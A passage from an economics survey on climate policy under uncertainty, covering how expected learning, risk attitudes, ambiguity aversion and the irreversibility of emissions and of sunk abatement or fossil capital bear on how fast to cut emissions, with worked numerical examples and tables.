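Ulph's point about falling costs has more support. When *b* falls from 10 to 5, today's emissions without learning rise from 2.86 to 4.44, because a government that will emit little later can emit more now. But this argument relies on cheap technology, and it undercuts the argument from learning, because as clean energy gets cheaper, later emissions reach zero sooner and expected learning becomes more likely to favor caution.

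He also accepts that governments may have to act more drastically later. The two-period model makes this easier than it would be in practice, because it includes no extra cost for changing course quickly. *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies* (Bauer, Mcisaac and Hallegatte, 2024) includes both these adjustment costs and climate uncertainty. They find that the two together make the least-cost investment strategy more aggressive.

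## How attitudes to risk decide between caution and delay

The government in Ulph and Ulph's model cared only about expected values. Gollier and colleagues asked how a risk-averse society should respond to the prospect of learning, to find out whether economics supports the precautionary principle. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

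Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, distinguishes prevention, which means managing a risk whose probabilities are settled, from precaution, which means taking a temporary measure while knowledge is still changing. On this reading, the precautionary principle has economic support if a society that expects science to advance should do more today than an equally uncertain society that expects no such advance.

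### A good that may prove harmful

In the model of Gollier and colleagues, people consume an amount *c*₁ of some good now and *c*₂ later. Asbestos and fossil fuel are examples. A share δ (delta) of the early consumption can still do harm in the second period, so the harmful stock is δ*c*₁ + *c*₂. Each unit of the stock causes damage *x*, measured in units of consumption, and nobody knows *x* at the start. Society chooses *c*₁ and *c*₂ to make the following as large as possible on average:

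*u*(*c*₁) + *v*(*c*₂ − *x*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂)).

Here *u* and *v* are the utilities of the two periods. A signal about *x* arrives before the choice of *c*₂. For now, *c*₂ may be negative, which means removing some of the stock.

If *C* is the stock and *z* = 1 − *x* is the net benefit of a unit consumed later, people have *zC* − δ*c*₁ left in the second period. This has the same form as a saving problem. Consuming a unit today reduces later wealth by δ units, and choosing *C* is like choosing how much to invest in an asset with the uncertain return *z*.

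Damage here is proportional to the stock, whereas in the emissions model it rose increasingly steeply. A risk-neutral society would therefore consume without limit if it expected *z* to be positive. Risk aversion makes a moderate amount of consumption best, so the effect of learning depends on the shape of *v*.

### Why better information has two effects

A society that expects an informative signal can plan to consume a lot if the good turns out to be fairly safe and little if it doesn't. As in Epstein's saving model, this makes the second period better on average, which is a reason to consume more now. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect. Its strength depends on absolute risk aversion, *A*, which measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as people become better off.

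The same plan also makes the second period more variable. After good news, society exposes itself heavily to a risk that has become smaller but has not gone away. Greater variability encourages caution today if people are prudent, meaning that they save more when their future becomes riskier. Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Treich (2003) note in *Optimal consumption and the timing of the resolution of uncertainty* that people save for this reason when their marginal utility is convex. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit is worth 1/100 to someone who has 100. To someone with the same average wealth but an even chance of having 50 or 150, it is worth 1/75 on average, a third more. Absolute prudence, *P*, measures the strength of this motive, and Gollier and colleagues call the resulting caution the precautionary effect.

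For small risks, a short calculation shows how the two effects compare. Let *m* be the average of *z* and *s* the average of *z*², both given the signal. The best stock is then approximately *m*/(*As*). It raises average second-period consumption by *m*²/(*As*) and gives it a variance of about *m*²/(*A*²*s*). The higher average lowers marginal utility by a fraction *m*²/*s*, and the variance raises it by (*P*/2*A*) times that fraction. The expected marginal utility of later consumption is therefore about

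*v*′ × [1 − *m*²/*s* + (*P*/2*A*) × *m*²/*s*],

where *v*′ is its value when *C* is zero.

The ratio *m*²/*s* is convex in beliefs, so better information raises its average. Both effects grow in proportion, and the precautionary effect is larger exactly when *P* is greater than 2*A*. In that case, learning makes later consumption more valuable at the margin, so society should consume less today.

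### Which preferences pass the test

The condition *P* ≥ 2*A* is stricter than ordinary prudence, which requires only that *P* be positive. Economists often also assume that people become less averse to a given small risk as they get richer, but that requires only *P* ≥ *A*.

For utility with constant relative risk aversion, *P* ≥ 2*A* holds when the coefficient is 1 or less, the same threshold as in Epstein's saving model. The table gives the result for several common utility functions when nothing limits later consumption.

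| Second-period utility | Prudence and risk aversion | Effect of better information on consumption today |
|---|---|---|
| Constant relative risk aversion below 1 | *P* > 2*A* | Lowers it |
| Logarithmic (coefficient of 1) | *P* = 2*A* | None |
| Constant relative risk aversion above 1 | *P* between *A* and 2*A* | Raises it |
| Exponential (constant absolute risk aversion) | *P* = *A* | Raises it |
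| Quadratic | *P* = 0 | Raises it |

All of these functions belong to the HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion) family, in which 1/*A* is a linear function of consumption. Within this family, comparing *P* with 2*A* gives the direction for every risk and every pair of ranked signals.

Gollier and colleagues prove that, for every utility function outside the family, better information lowers consumption today in some situations and raises it in others. If the risk is small or the damage can take only two values, the condition still determines whether consumption rises or falls for any utility function, as long as it holds at every level of consumption. The two-value case covers a substance that is either harmless or harmful to a known degree, but not climate damage, which could take any value over a wide range.

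Gollier and colleagues offer an argument for accepting *P* ≥ 2*A*. The economists Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proposed measuring risk aversion by −*v*″/(*v*′)² instead of the usual −*v*″/*v*′. If risk aversion by this measure falls as people get richer, *P* ≥ 2*A* follows. But this only restates the assumption in terms of a different measure, without giving evidence that people are that prudent.

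### Adding the limit on later consumption

Gollier and colleagues then required *c*₂ to be at least zero, the same limit Ulph and Ulph put on later emissions. They proved that learning still lowers consumption today if *P* ≥ 2*A* and either utility is HARA, the risk is small, or the risk has two outcomes. The irreversibility and precautionary effects then work in the same direction, but they conflict if *P* is below 2*A*.

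Their numerical example sets δ at 0.9 and damage *x* at either 1.15 or 0.8, with equal chances. Consuming a unit later therefore brings a net loss of 0.15 or a net gain of 0.2. In both periods people also have a fixed 100 units from other sources, and utility has constant relative risk aversion over the total. One of two equally likely signals arrives before the second period. Gollier and colleagues varied its accuracy from 50%, which is useless, to 70%. Solving the model gives these amounts for consumption today:

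| Relative risk aversion | Useless signal | 70% signal, *c*₂ may be negative | 70% signal, *c*₂ at least zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

With a coefficient of 0.5, learning cuts consumption today from 10 to about 4, and to less than 2 with the limit. (The figure of 4 assumes that society can remove what is left of its early consumption but cannot push the total stock below zero. If it could, the answer would be about 2.3, and the limit would make much less difference.)

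Both effects appear in this case. With a useless signal, society plans to consume about 143 later. With the 70% signal and the limit, it consumes more than 500 after good news and nothing after bad news. On average, what people have in the second period, including the fixed 100, rises from about 95 to 123, but the range widens from 68–121 to 21–202.

With logarithmic utility, learning makes no difference until the limit starts to bind, which happens once the signal is right more than about 55% of the time. Beyond that point, the irreversibility effect acts alone and lowers consumption. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may help explain why climate models with logarithmic utility and no such limit found little or no effect from learning.

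With a coefficient of 2, consumption rises at first as the signal improves, falls slightly when the signal is right about 57% of the time, and is rising again at about 67%. It varies only between about 2.9 and 3.1. This mainly proves that, once the limit applies, the direction of the effect on consumption can depend on how good the science is expected to be, even for one utility function.

Gollier and colleagues gave more attention to the precautionary effect because they thought it unlikely that anyone would want negative emissions. Yet in their own example, a slightly informative signal is enough to make the lower limit of zero emissions bind. The net benefit of a later unit doesn't fall as more is consumed, so later consumption drops to zero as soon as expected damage exceeds 1. The limit would bind less often if the first units were especially valuable, as the first uses of fossil fuel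 may be.

### Where estimates of risk aversion lie

Gollier and colleagues reported that estimates of relative risk aversion ranged from 0.1 to 100. Explaining why shares have earned so much more than bonds would require a value of around 30. If that value were right, learning would favor consuming more today.

Later evidence narrows the range. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how people spread consumption over time. The median estimate was 1.26 in economics journals and 17.82 in finance journals. They also found strong publication bias, meaning that researchers and journals tend to favor large, statistically significant estimates. After correcting for it, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

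The finance values fall in the range where learning raises consumption today, and the economics value falls on the boundary. These estimates therefore give little support to the claim that the precautionary effect dominates. They aren't conclusive on their own, though, because Elminejad and colleagues included only studies that separate risk aversion from another preference, while Gollier and colleagues' model combines the two.

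### Two preferences in one number

Here, as in Epstein's model, the curvature of utility determines both people's dislike of risk and their reluctance to shift consumption between periods. These preferences need not go together. Someone may refuse to gamble with a pension but be happy to live frugally for ten years to retire rich.

Suppose that γ (gamma) measures aversion to risk and ρ (rho) measures resistance to shifting consumption over time. Economists usually separate the two with what they call recursive utility. Future consumption is first reduced to the certain amount that the person would accept in its place, using γ, and that amount is then compared with consumption today, using ρ. In the numerical example without the limit on *c*₂, the certain amount is (100 − 0.9*c*₁) × *H*, where *H* depends on γ and on the quality of the signal. The best *c*₁ satisfies

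(100 + *c*₁)^(−ρ) = 0.9 × (100 − 0.9*c*₁)^(−ρ) × *H*^(1 − ρ).

Better information always raises *H*. If ρ is below 1, this raises the right-hand side, which is the value given up by consuming today, so *c*₁ falls. If ρ is above 1, *c*₁ rises. Risk aversion affects the size of the change but not its direction.

For example, a society with γ = 2 and ρ = 0.5 lowers consumption today from 10.8 to 9.1 when it expects the 70% signal. With the two values swapped, it raises consumption from 3.3 to 6.4. The more risk-averse society becomes more cautious. Narain and colleagues' simulations of Epstein's saving problem showed the same pattern.

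The estimate of ρ therefore matters most here. Elminejad and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which Havranek estimates the elasticity of substitution, 1/ρ, at about one third, so ρ is about 3. With γ = 1 and ρ = 3, the 70% signal raises consumption today from 2.2 to 4.5 in the example, and to 4.0 even with the limit on *c*₂. With these values, expected learning favors delay in the model, and the irreversibility effect is too weak to reverse that.

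These estimates describe households planning their own lives. When damage arrives a century from now, the people who bear it will not have chosen *c*₁, so ρ also reflects a judgment about fairness between generations. Household data can't settle that judgment, and someone who objects only weakly to inequality between generations could defend a ρ below 1.

Separating risk aversion from resistance to shifting consumption over time also matters for climate policy when learning is not the issue. In *Risk Aversion, Intergenerational Equity and Climate Change*, Ha-Duong and Treich (2004) found that higher risk aversion calls for more control of emissions, while higher resistance to shifting consumption calls for less. These effects partly cancel in a model that uses one number for both. When they separated the two, the best energy tax became several times more sensitive to preferences.

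Recursive utility adds a complication because people may care when they learn something even if they can't act on it. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) ask how much someone would pay to learn a lifetime consumption path that was already fixed. The amount is zero under ordinary expected utility but can be positive under recursive utility. The calculation above avoids this because the signal and the damage both arrive in the second period. In a model with many periods, an analyst would have to separate the value of using information from the value of simply having it.

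### When the probabilities are unknown

Everything so far assumes that society can assign a probability to each level of damage. In *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (2002), Claude Henry, who had introduced the irreversibility effect with his example of the forest motorway, and Marc Henry argue that the principle is instead about cases where science does not supply a single set of probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity. A society can face ambiguity even if it expects no further information, so in their view the principle does not depend on learning.

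One of their examples has four outcomes and two scientific theories. An investment loses 110 in a catastrophe, loses 10 in a bad outcome, gains 10 in a good one and gains 110 in a windfall. The two theories give these probabilities:

| | Catastrophe | Bad | Good | Windfall | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 1% | 49% | 45% | 5% | +4 |
| Theory 2 | 5% | 45% | 49% | 1% | −4 |

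Someone who gives the theories equal weight expects to break even. An ambiguity-averse person gives more weight to the second theory and turns the investment down.

Lange and Treich found no general answer to whether ambiguity aversion favors early abatement, even in a simple two-period model of a pollutant that accumulates. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, identify two effects. "Ambiguity pessimism" gives more weight to the cases where the climate is highly sensitive to emissions, which favors abatement. "Ambiguity prudence" is the counterpart of ordinary prudence and usually also raises the willingness to invest in a better future. However, the nonlinear relationship between warming and welfare can change the size of the second effect or even reverse it.

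The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on what is ambiguous. AlphaGalileo's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* describes a model in which the best policy without ambiguity cuts emissions by 51.49%. Aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds raises the cut to 56.93%, and aversion to ambiguity about economic damage raises it to 54.11%. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement lowers it to 48.79%, because the decision-maker gives more weight to the possibility that abatement is expensive. According to a VoxEU column, the simple result that ambiguity aversion favors abatement assumes that the cost of cutting emissions is known. The column calls this a reasonable simplification because costs are thought to be much less uncertain than benefits.

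Jensen and Traeger measured the effect of ambiguity aversion in DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. Their planner does not know the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The planner starts with a best guess of 3°C and revises it each year using new temperature data, though random weather variation slows the learning. Under the best policy, ambiguity aversion hardly changes the carbon tax. It matters more if atmospheric carbon is already far above the best level, but even then it is not the main influence on the tax.

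Earlier studies found much larger effects of ambiguity aversion. Jensen and Traeger attribute the difference partly to how those studies modeled preferences and policy. Some judged each policy only by its worst expected result, which amounts to infinite aversion to ambiguity. Others fixed climate policy in advance or, like a 2020 study by Barnett and colleagues, left out learning. Ambiguity aversion is a weaker argument for early abatement when learning is expected, because a planner who can respond to bad news has less to fear from not knowing the probabilities. However, Jensen and Traeger tested only moderately large aversion.

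Gollier and Treich (2012) conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the advice to preserve more flexibility when the future is more uncertain has "a weak economic basis". The irreversibility effect supports this advice, but other effects, such as the wish to transfer more wealth to an uncertain future, can counteract it.

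## Sunk abatement capital against accumulating emissions

The two-period emissions model left out the equipment that reduces emissions, so a government could cut deeply after bad news and emit freely after good news without being left with unneeded scrubbers or power stations. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) added this equipment. The two reasons for caution then conflict, because a government that invests less in control, in case the equipment turns out to be useless, also emits more of a gas that stays in the air.

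### Two limits on changing course

Each irreversibility limits what the government can do after the news arrives. As before, net emissions cannot go below zero. The government also cannot hold less equipment than remains from its earlier purchase after wear, so if it bought too much, it must keep the excess. Bretteville and Aaheim (2003), in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, show using their own model that each limit creates an option value only if the government might reach it.

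They also summarize Kolstad's theoretical result that learning has no effect on today's decision if it is slow enough compared with the decay of the pollutant and the wear of the equipment. Presumably this is because the effects of emitting too much or investing too much in abatement will have mostly faded by the time the government discovers the mistake. If learning is faster, the two limits can have opposite effects on today's emissions. Which effect is larger depends on the rates of decay and wear and on how much damage the government expects.

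Suppose, for example, that a government would emit 10 units in each of two periods if it did nothing. It leases *k*₁ units of control equipment in the first period and *k*₂ in the second. Each unit prevents one unit of emissions per period, and leasing *k* units for a period costs *k*²/2. None of the pollutant decays, so the final stock is *M* = 20 − *k*₁ − *k*₂, and it causes damage of θ*M* + *M*²/4. The government learns θ between the two periods.

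"Sunk" means that the first lease runs through both periods. The average value of θ is 2 in both columns of the table. News about θ changes the harm from one more unit by the same amount whatever the size of the stock, whereas in the earlier emissions model it also changed how steeply the harm rose. If neither limit applies, the government therefore first leases 6 units whether or not it expects news. Any other number in the table is due to one of the limits.

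| Limits that apply | First-period equipment if θ is 0 or 4, with equal chances | First-period equipment if θ is 10 with one chance in five, and otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Emissions cannot go below zero | 6.00 | 6.10 |
| Equipment is sunk | 5.50 | 5.38 |
| Both | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both, but a quarter of the equipment wears out between periods | 6.00 | 6.10 |

Good news always makes the government want less equipment than it has, so the limit on equipment binds easily. The limit on emissions binds only after very bad news. A government that started with 6 units wants to prevent about 7.3 of its 10 units of later emissions if θ turns out to be 4. If θ turns out to be 10, it wants to prevent 11.3, which is more than the 10 available. Sunk equipment therefore has the larger effect in both columns until some of it wears out. Once a quarter of the equipment is lost, the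 government has less than it wants even after good news, and only the limit on emissions matters.

### The simulation and its critics

Kolstad's other 1996 paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, simulates the climate and the economy when the damage from warming is uncertain and learning reduces the uncertainty over time. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher 1998) reports that investment in abatement in this simulation was lower when the equipment was sunk, but no higher when the stock of greenhouse gases was irreversible. Kolstad also suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one, which fits a model where the main risk is committing too much.

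Bretteville and Aaheim report two criticisms. The economists Brekke and Lystad noticed that Kolstad's model assumes equipment lasts forever, and showed that a small rate of wear reverses his conclusion. The last row of the table shows the same reversal when a quarter of the equipment is lost between the two periods, which is less than 3% a year if the periods are ten years apart.

Fisher and Narain made the other criticism, that the zero limit never binds in Kolstad's simulation. The simulation therefore could not have shown any effect from that limit, and it provides little evidence about a world where governments plan to reach zero emissions.

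### Why the same authors reached opposite rankings

Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, studied a two-period model in which society may learn about the damage before the second period. They found that the best first-period investment in abatement is lower when equipment costs are sunk and higher when the stock of greenhouse gases doesn't decay, and that sunk costs have the stronger effect. Bretteville and Aaheim explain that the concentration of greenhouse gases changes little over ten years. A decade of delay therefore adds only modestly to the stock, while money spent on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary is lost.

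The same two economists had earlier reached the opposite ranking. In their working papers, people divide a fixed income between consumption, which causes emissions, and abatement equipment, and a catastrophe may happen at any time. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, found that the accumulating gases had a stronger effect than the equipment, and called this "somewhat at odds with earlier findings". Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, found the same for stock pollutants in general, including nuclear waste.

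Both of these papers concentrate on the steady state, a long-run position in which new investment just replaces worn-out equipment and new emissions just replace what decays. Whether people can sell their equipment makes no difference there, because nobody wants to sell any. The decay rate does make a difference. If a unit of the pollutant causes harm *h* per year, its total harm is

*h*/(*r* + *d* + *p*),

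where *r* is the discount rate, *d* the decay rate and *p* the hazard rate of the catastrophe. With *r* at 3% and *p* at 1%, a pollutant that decays at 6% a year does total harm of 10*h*, and one that never decays does 25*h*. People therefore invest more in abatement when the pollutant lasts longer.

Learning plays no part in this calculation, because nobody in the 1999 and 2000 models can act on new information. Narain and Fisher use "irreversibility effect" for any change in the best emissions level that results from rigid equipment or a lasting stock of past emissions. That change is reasonable to measure, but it isn't the effect of expected learning.

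The 1998 paper is harder to dismiss because its simulations include learning. When a catastrophe happens, people find out whether the damage is high or low and can then adjust. With a fixed risk of catastrophe, making equipment harder to convert changed consumption by less than 1%. Narain and Fisher represented a more irreversible pollutant stock by lowering its decay rate from 50% to 30% per period. When the risk depended on the stock, this reduced consumption by 10% to 35%, which left more for abatement. But the reduction was in the same range when people could not learn, so most of it seems to come from the pollutant's longer life.

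The simulation was also unlikely to show much effect from sunk equipment. According to the paper's list of parameter values, people could still convert half of the "irreversible" equipment into consumption each period, so a government would have little reason to hesitate before investing.

The 2003 result is the better guide to how much to invest this decade. Narain and Fisher themselves wrote in 2000 that the main issue for greenhouse gases is how soon and how strictly to control emissions, and that the steady state probably matters less. Still, a two-period model may understate the effects of repeated delays. Bretteville and Aaheim cite a three-period model by Asbjørn Torvanger in which the irreversibility of climate change dominates, at least when the probability of an irreversible change depends on human emissions.

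### When the risk depends on the stock

Fisher and Narain call a risk "endogenous" if its probability depends on the stock of greenhouse gases. If the risk of catastrophe is endogenous, investing in abatement makes a catastrophe less likely as well as reducing ordinary damage. In their 2003 model, this added benefit raises the best first-period investment, no matter how sunk the equipment is or how slowly the gases decay. The effect is again weaker than that of sunk equipment.

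In the 1998 simulations, this kind of catastrophe risk eliminated the small effect of sunk equipment. Equipment that lowers the risk stays useful until the catastrophe happens, so people have little reason to want to reverse the investment.

Narain and Fisher's result that slower decay lowers consumption holds only if the risk of catastrophe doesn't rise too steeply. In the formula for total harm, a higher hazard rate works like a higher discount rate, since harm in later years matters less if there may be no later years. In the 2000 paper, a catastrophe reduces welfare to zero forever. If slower decay makes the catastrophe much more likely, people in that model may consume more now instead of saving for a future they don't expect to see.

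### What makes equipment sunk

Some of the disagreement is about what "sunk" means. Narain and Fisher say that Kolstad treats equipment as sunk if it is durable, meaning that it wears out slowly. They object that a policymaker's real worry is being unable to turn the equipment into something else if the damage proves negligible. They therefore call equipment sunk if converting it to consumption or to another kind of capital is prohibitively expensive, so equipment that is durable but cheap to convert would not count.

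Convertibility determines whether a mistaken investment can be reversed, and durability determines how long the mistake lasts if it can't. A truck lasts for years but is easy to resell, while a used filter lasts only a few months but has no buyer. In the example with leased equipment, though, the limit on reducing abatement capital binds only if the government can neither return the equipment nor wait for it to wear out. A model that varies only convertibility or only durability can easily miss the effect of this limit.

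In their theoretical results, the effect of sunkness on steady-state investment depends on how "sunk" is defined. Sunkness has no effect if it means that equipment is not convertible, but if it means that equipment is durable, more sunkness lowers investment, provided that extra equipment doesn't lose its usefulness too quickly. Investment falls largely because durable equipment needs replacing less often. This doesn't imply less abatement, since the total amount of equipment, and therefore emissions, could rise or fall.

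Narain and Fisher also disagree with Kolstad and with Ulph and Ulph about what makes the stock irreversible. They require the stock to barely decay, in addition to the zero limit. This is a sensible description of a lasting pollutant, but it makes comparisons difficult because changing the decay rate also changes the expected damage. Adding the zero limit changes only what a government can do in response to bad news.

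In the 2000 paper, Narain and Fisher also argue that policymakers rarely have to worry about having too much abatement equipment. That may be true of the equipment they inherit, but the argument for waiting is about how much they would have if they invested heavily and then got good news.

### Choosing when to act

In the two-period models, the news arrives on a fixed date. Pindyck's papers of 2000 and 2002 treat it as arriving continuously and ask when, if ever, a government should adopt a policy that it can adopt only once. A simple version of his model has a government that can pay a sunk cost *K* to end emissions of *E* units a year. Each unit in the air causes harm of θ per year, and θ drifts randomly with no trend. The benefit of adopting the policy now is

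θ*E*/[*r*(*r* + *d*)],

and an ordinary cost-benefit test would adopt it once the benefit exceeds *K*.

A government that can wait should hold out for more. The benefit has to reach *K* × *g*/(*g* − 1), where *g* is the positive solution of

½*v*²*g*(*g* − 1) = *r*

and *v* is the yearly volatility of θ. With a discount rate of 4%, the benefit must be about 1.4 times the cost if volatility is 10%, twice the cost if it is 20%, and 3.7 times if it is 40%. Waiting lets the government avoid the sunk cost if θ falls, and a more volatile θ can fall further.

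In Pindyck's model, the decay rate affects only the benefit, not the multiple. The benefit is twice as large for a pollutant that never decays as for one that decays at 4% a year. Because damage is linear, the harm from a new unit doesn't depend on the stock already there, so permanent damage creates no option value.

Saphores and Carr used similar methods but made the stock itself uncertain, with damage that rises more and more steeply as the stock grows. In their model, the government can make one permanent cut in emissions at a sunk cost. When volatility is low, either irreversibility can dominate. A little volatility brings the cut forward if cutting is cheap compared with the damage, but it can postpone an expensive cut. When volatility is high enough, the government should cut at once.

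Greater volatility favors waiting in Pindyck's model but eventually favors acting in Saphores and Carr's, because in theirs it also raises expected damage without changing the cost of the cut. If damage is the square of the stock, a certain stock of 10 causes damage of 100, but an even chance of 5 or 15 causes 125 on average. This would matter even to a government that would never learn anything. Saphores and Carr's argument for immediate action also relies on expected damage becoming arbitrarily large, which assumes that damage can grow without limit.

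In their model, faster decay of the pollutant and a higher discount rate each justify waiting until the stock is larger. Both also raise the volatility at which immediate action becomes best. They warn that even volatility that looks small may be enough, and that the option to delay can be worth as much as the whole cost of the cut. An analysis that replaces the uncertain stock with its average could therefore be badly wrong.

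Assuming that a government can adopt a policy only once probably exaggerates how much is at stake when it decides, because most governments can add abatement equipment gradually. Bretteville and Aaheim cite a model by Aaheim in which both irreversibilities, sunk capital and accumulating emissions, significantly affect the best level of abatement but tend to offset each other if the government updates its policy often.

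### How much clean investment is sunk

*Climate Investment Irreversibility* (Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a global database of business relationships to study companies' contracts related to decarbonization. It classifies joint ventures, research collaborations, integrated product partnerships and equity investments as more irreversible, and contracts for supply, licensing, distribution, marketing and manufacturing as more reversible.

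By this measure, 27% of decarbonization contracts are irreversible, compared with 22% of all contracts. Research collaborations more than account for the gap, since they make up 21% of decarbonization contracts but only 7% of all contracts. Other irreversible contracts make up about 6% of decarbonization contracts and 15% of all contracts. Clean investment thus seems unusually hard to reverse mainly because so much of it is still research.

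The share also varies with the technology. It is highest for retrofitting buildings, sustainable aviation fuel and ocean power, and lowest for rooftop solar and onshore wind, which are mature and have become much cheaper. Companies can also often choose between buying a technology and helping to develop it. Delta Air Lines has bought sustainable aviation fuel from suppliers, while Korean Air has joined research partnerships to develop it.

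The main finding fits the theory that sunk costs make investors wait. Carbon pricing is associated with a rise of 4.2 percentage points in the probability that a company has reversible decarbonization contracts, and 2.3 points for irreversible ones. The association with irreversible contracts is almost three times as strong in politically stable countries, where a government is less likely to abandon its policy. But stable countries differ in many other ways, so stability may not fully explain the gap. The climate models also differ from this setting because they involve governments uncertain about damage rather than companies uncertain about policy.

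These figures describe contracts, not physical equipment, so they don't show how much of a plant's cost its owner could recover. A company that buys solar panels from a supplier has a "reversible" contract by this measure, even if it would lose most of what it paid by taking the panels down. A supply contract can also commit a buyer for many years.

For a government deciding how much to abate, the potential loss from building now depends on what the equipment would still produce as well as its resale value. If a wind farm costs 100 and would produce electricity worth 90 even if carbon dioxide turned out to be harmless, that good news would mean a loss of only 10, even if the owner could not sell the farm. With equipment that costs 100 and only captures carbon dioxide, the loss would be the full 100. In the build-now-or-wait inequality, the wind farm is therefore equivalent to a plant whose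 cost is 90% recoverable. This makes the case for delay much stronger for carbon capture than for clean power that is nearly competitive. The case for delaying clean power is weaker still if the utility would otherwise build a coal plant, because the cost of that plant would also be sunk.

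## Polluting capital is sunk too

Kolstad's result that sunk abatement equipment favors waiting assumes that a government keeps its money if it doesn't buy the equipment. But an economy with growing demand for electricity, steel and transport has to build something while it waits. If it doesn't build clean equipment, it builds coal-fired power stations, furnaces and roads. Most of their cost is also sunk, and they lead to emissions for decades.

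### What a city builds while it waits

Suppose a city needs a power station for the next twenty years. A coal station costs 10 and a clean one 14, and both cost the same to run. The coal station's emissions cause either no harm or harm valued at 8 in each decade. After ten years the city will learn which, and it can then replace the coal station with a clean one. Half of the new station's life falls after the twenty years, so only half its cost, 7, is counted.

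If the emissions prove harmful, a city that built the coal station has spent 10 on it, suffered 8 of harm in the first decade and paid 7 for the replacement, for a total of 25. Clean power would have cost 14. If the emissions prove harmless, a city that built the clean station has wasted only 4, because the coal station would have cost 10.

Suppose the city could lease a coal station for 5 a decade. After bad news it would end the lease, and its total cost would be 20 instead of 25 because it would not pay for the unused half of the coal station. The table shows how likely harm has to be before the city should choose clean power at the start.

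| How the city gets coal power | No news expected | News expected after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Leases a station by the decade | 25% | 40% |
| Buys a station that it cannot resell | 25% | 27% |

The clean station is sunk in both rows. Expected learning favors coal in both because the city can switch away from coal after bad news. Owning the coal station removes most of this advantage.

The city might also keep the coal station running after bad news. When a lease ends, the city compares 7 for clean power with 5 for another decade of coal, so it switches if the harm is more than 2 a decade. A city that owns its station has already spent the money and switches only if the harm is more than 7. If the harm is between 2 and 7, it keeps running a station it would not choose again. A late discovery can therefore lead to either early scrapping or continued emissions.

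Rhoden (2026), in *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants*, identifies another reason why owners keep old plants open. Rhoden models 850 European plants whose owners decide every five years whether to close permanently, while the carbon price moves up and down. Because an owner can't reverse a closure, it may be worth waiting to see whether the price falls. This uncertainty raises the carbon price needed to justify closing by about a tenth, even though the expected price is the same. Once a polluting plant exists, expected learning is therefore a reason to keep it. The effect may matter little in Europe, since Rhoden finds that recent carbon prices are already high enough to justify closing plants of every fuel type. However, the model leaves out payments for keeping capacity available, which would make owners more reluctant to close.

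### Slow turnover and an unknown ceiling

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, studied slow-changing energy systems in a model that includes learning. A planner must keep carbon dioxide in the air below a ceiling at the lowest cost. The ceiling is equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, and the planner learns which in 2020. Cutting emissions by a share *x* has a yearly cost proportional to

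*x*² + *D*²*A*²,

where *A* is the yearly change in *x* and *D* is roughly the number of years the energy system takes to change. The first term is the lasting cost of using less carbon, and the second is the cost of changing course. Before discounting, deepening the cut by 2 percentage points a year for twenty years has twice the adjustment cost of deepening it by 1 point a year for forty.

A *D* of 20 years suits cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought that 40 to 60 years was more realistic for the whole system, because buildings, roads and the layout of cities last longer. New energy sources had also taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to half of their potential. With a discount rate of 3%, they obtained these results:

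| | *D* = 20 years | *D* = 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut in 2020, ceiling known to be 550 | 5% | 7% |
| Best cut in 2020, ceiling revealed in 2020 | 12% | 14% |
| Added cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997, ceiling known to be 550 | 3% | 10% |
| Added cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997, ceiling known to be 450 | 25% | 70% |

Slower turnover raises the best early cut by only 2 percentage points, but it nearly triples the cost of delay under the strictest ceiling. The effect on the early cut depends on how the model represents adjustment. With another formula, which adds a cost for speed only if the planner acts faster than equipment wears out, the cut with an unknown ceiling rises from 9% to 15%.

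In the main results, not knowing the ceiling has a larger effect than slow turnover. The planner cuts more because switching late to a 450 ceiling is very expensive, while having cut too much for a 650 ceiling costs less. If *D* is 50, learning the ceiling only in 2035 raises the best cut in 2020 from 14% to 21%. A planner who would never learn the ceiling would have to stay below 450 to be safe, and so would cut 24%, the same as if the ceiling were known to be 450. Expecting to learn sooner is therefore a reason to cut less at first, though still about twice as much as if the ceiling were known to be 550.

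The model may overstate the case for early cuts because the planner must stay below the ceiling at any cost. A government that weighed damage against cost might accept a small overshoot. Even so, little time remains if 450 parts per million is the right limit. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts this year's concentration at 427.7 parts per million and its growth at 2.2 a year. At that rate it will pass 450 in about ten years, much less time than it takes to change the energy system.

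### When to stop building coal stations

Rhoden cites an estimate that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure could emit more than 650 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if it keeps running. CSIRO gives the remaining budgets as 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C of warming, 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. That infrastructure could therefore use up about 63% of the 2°C budget and would exceed the other two.

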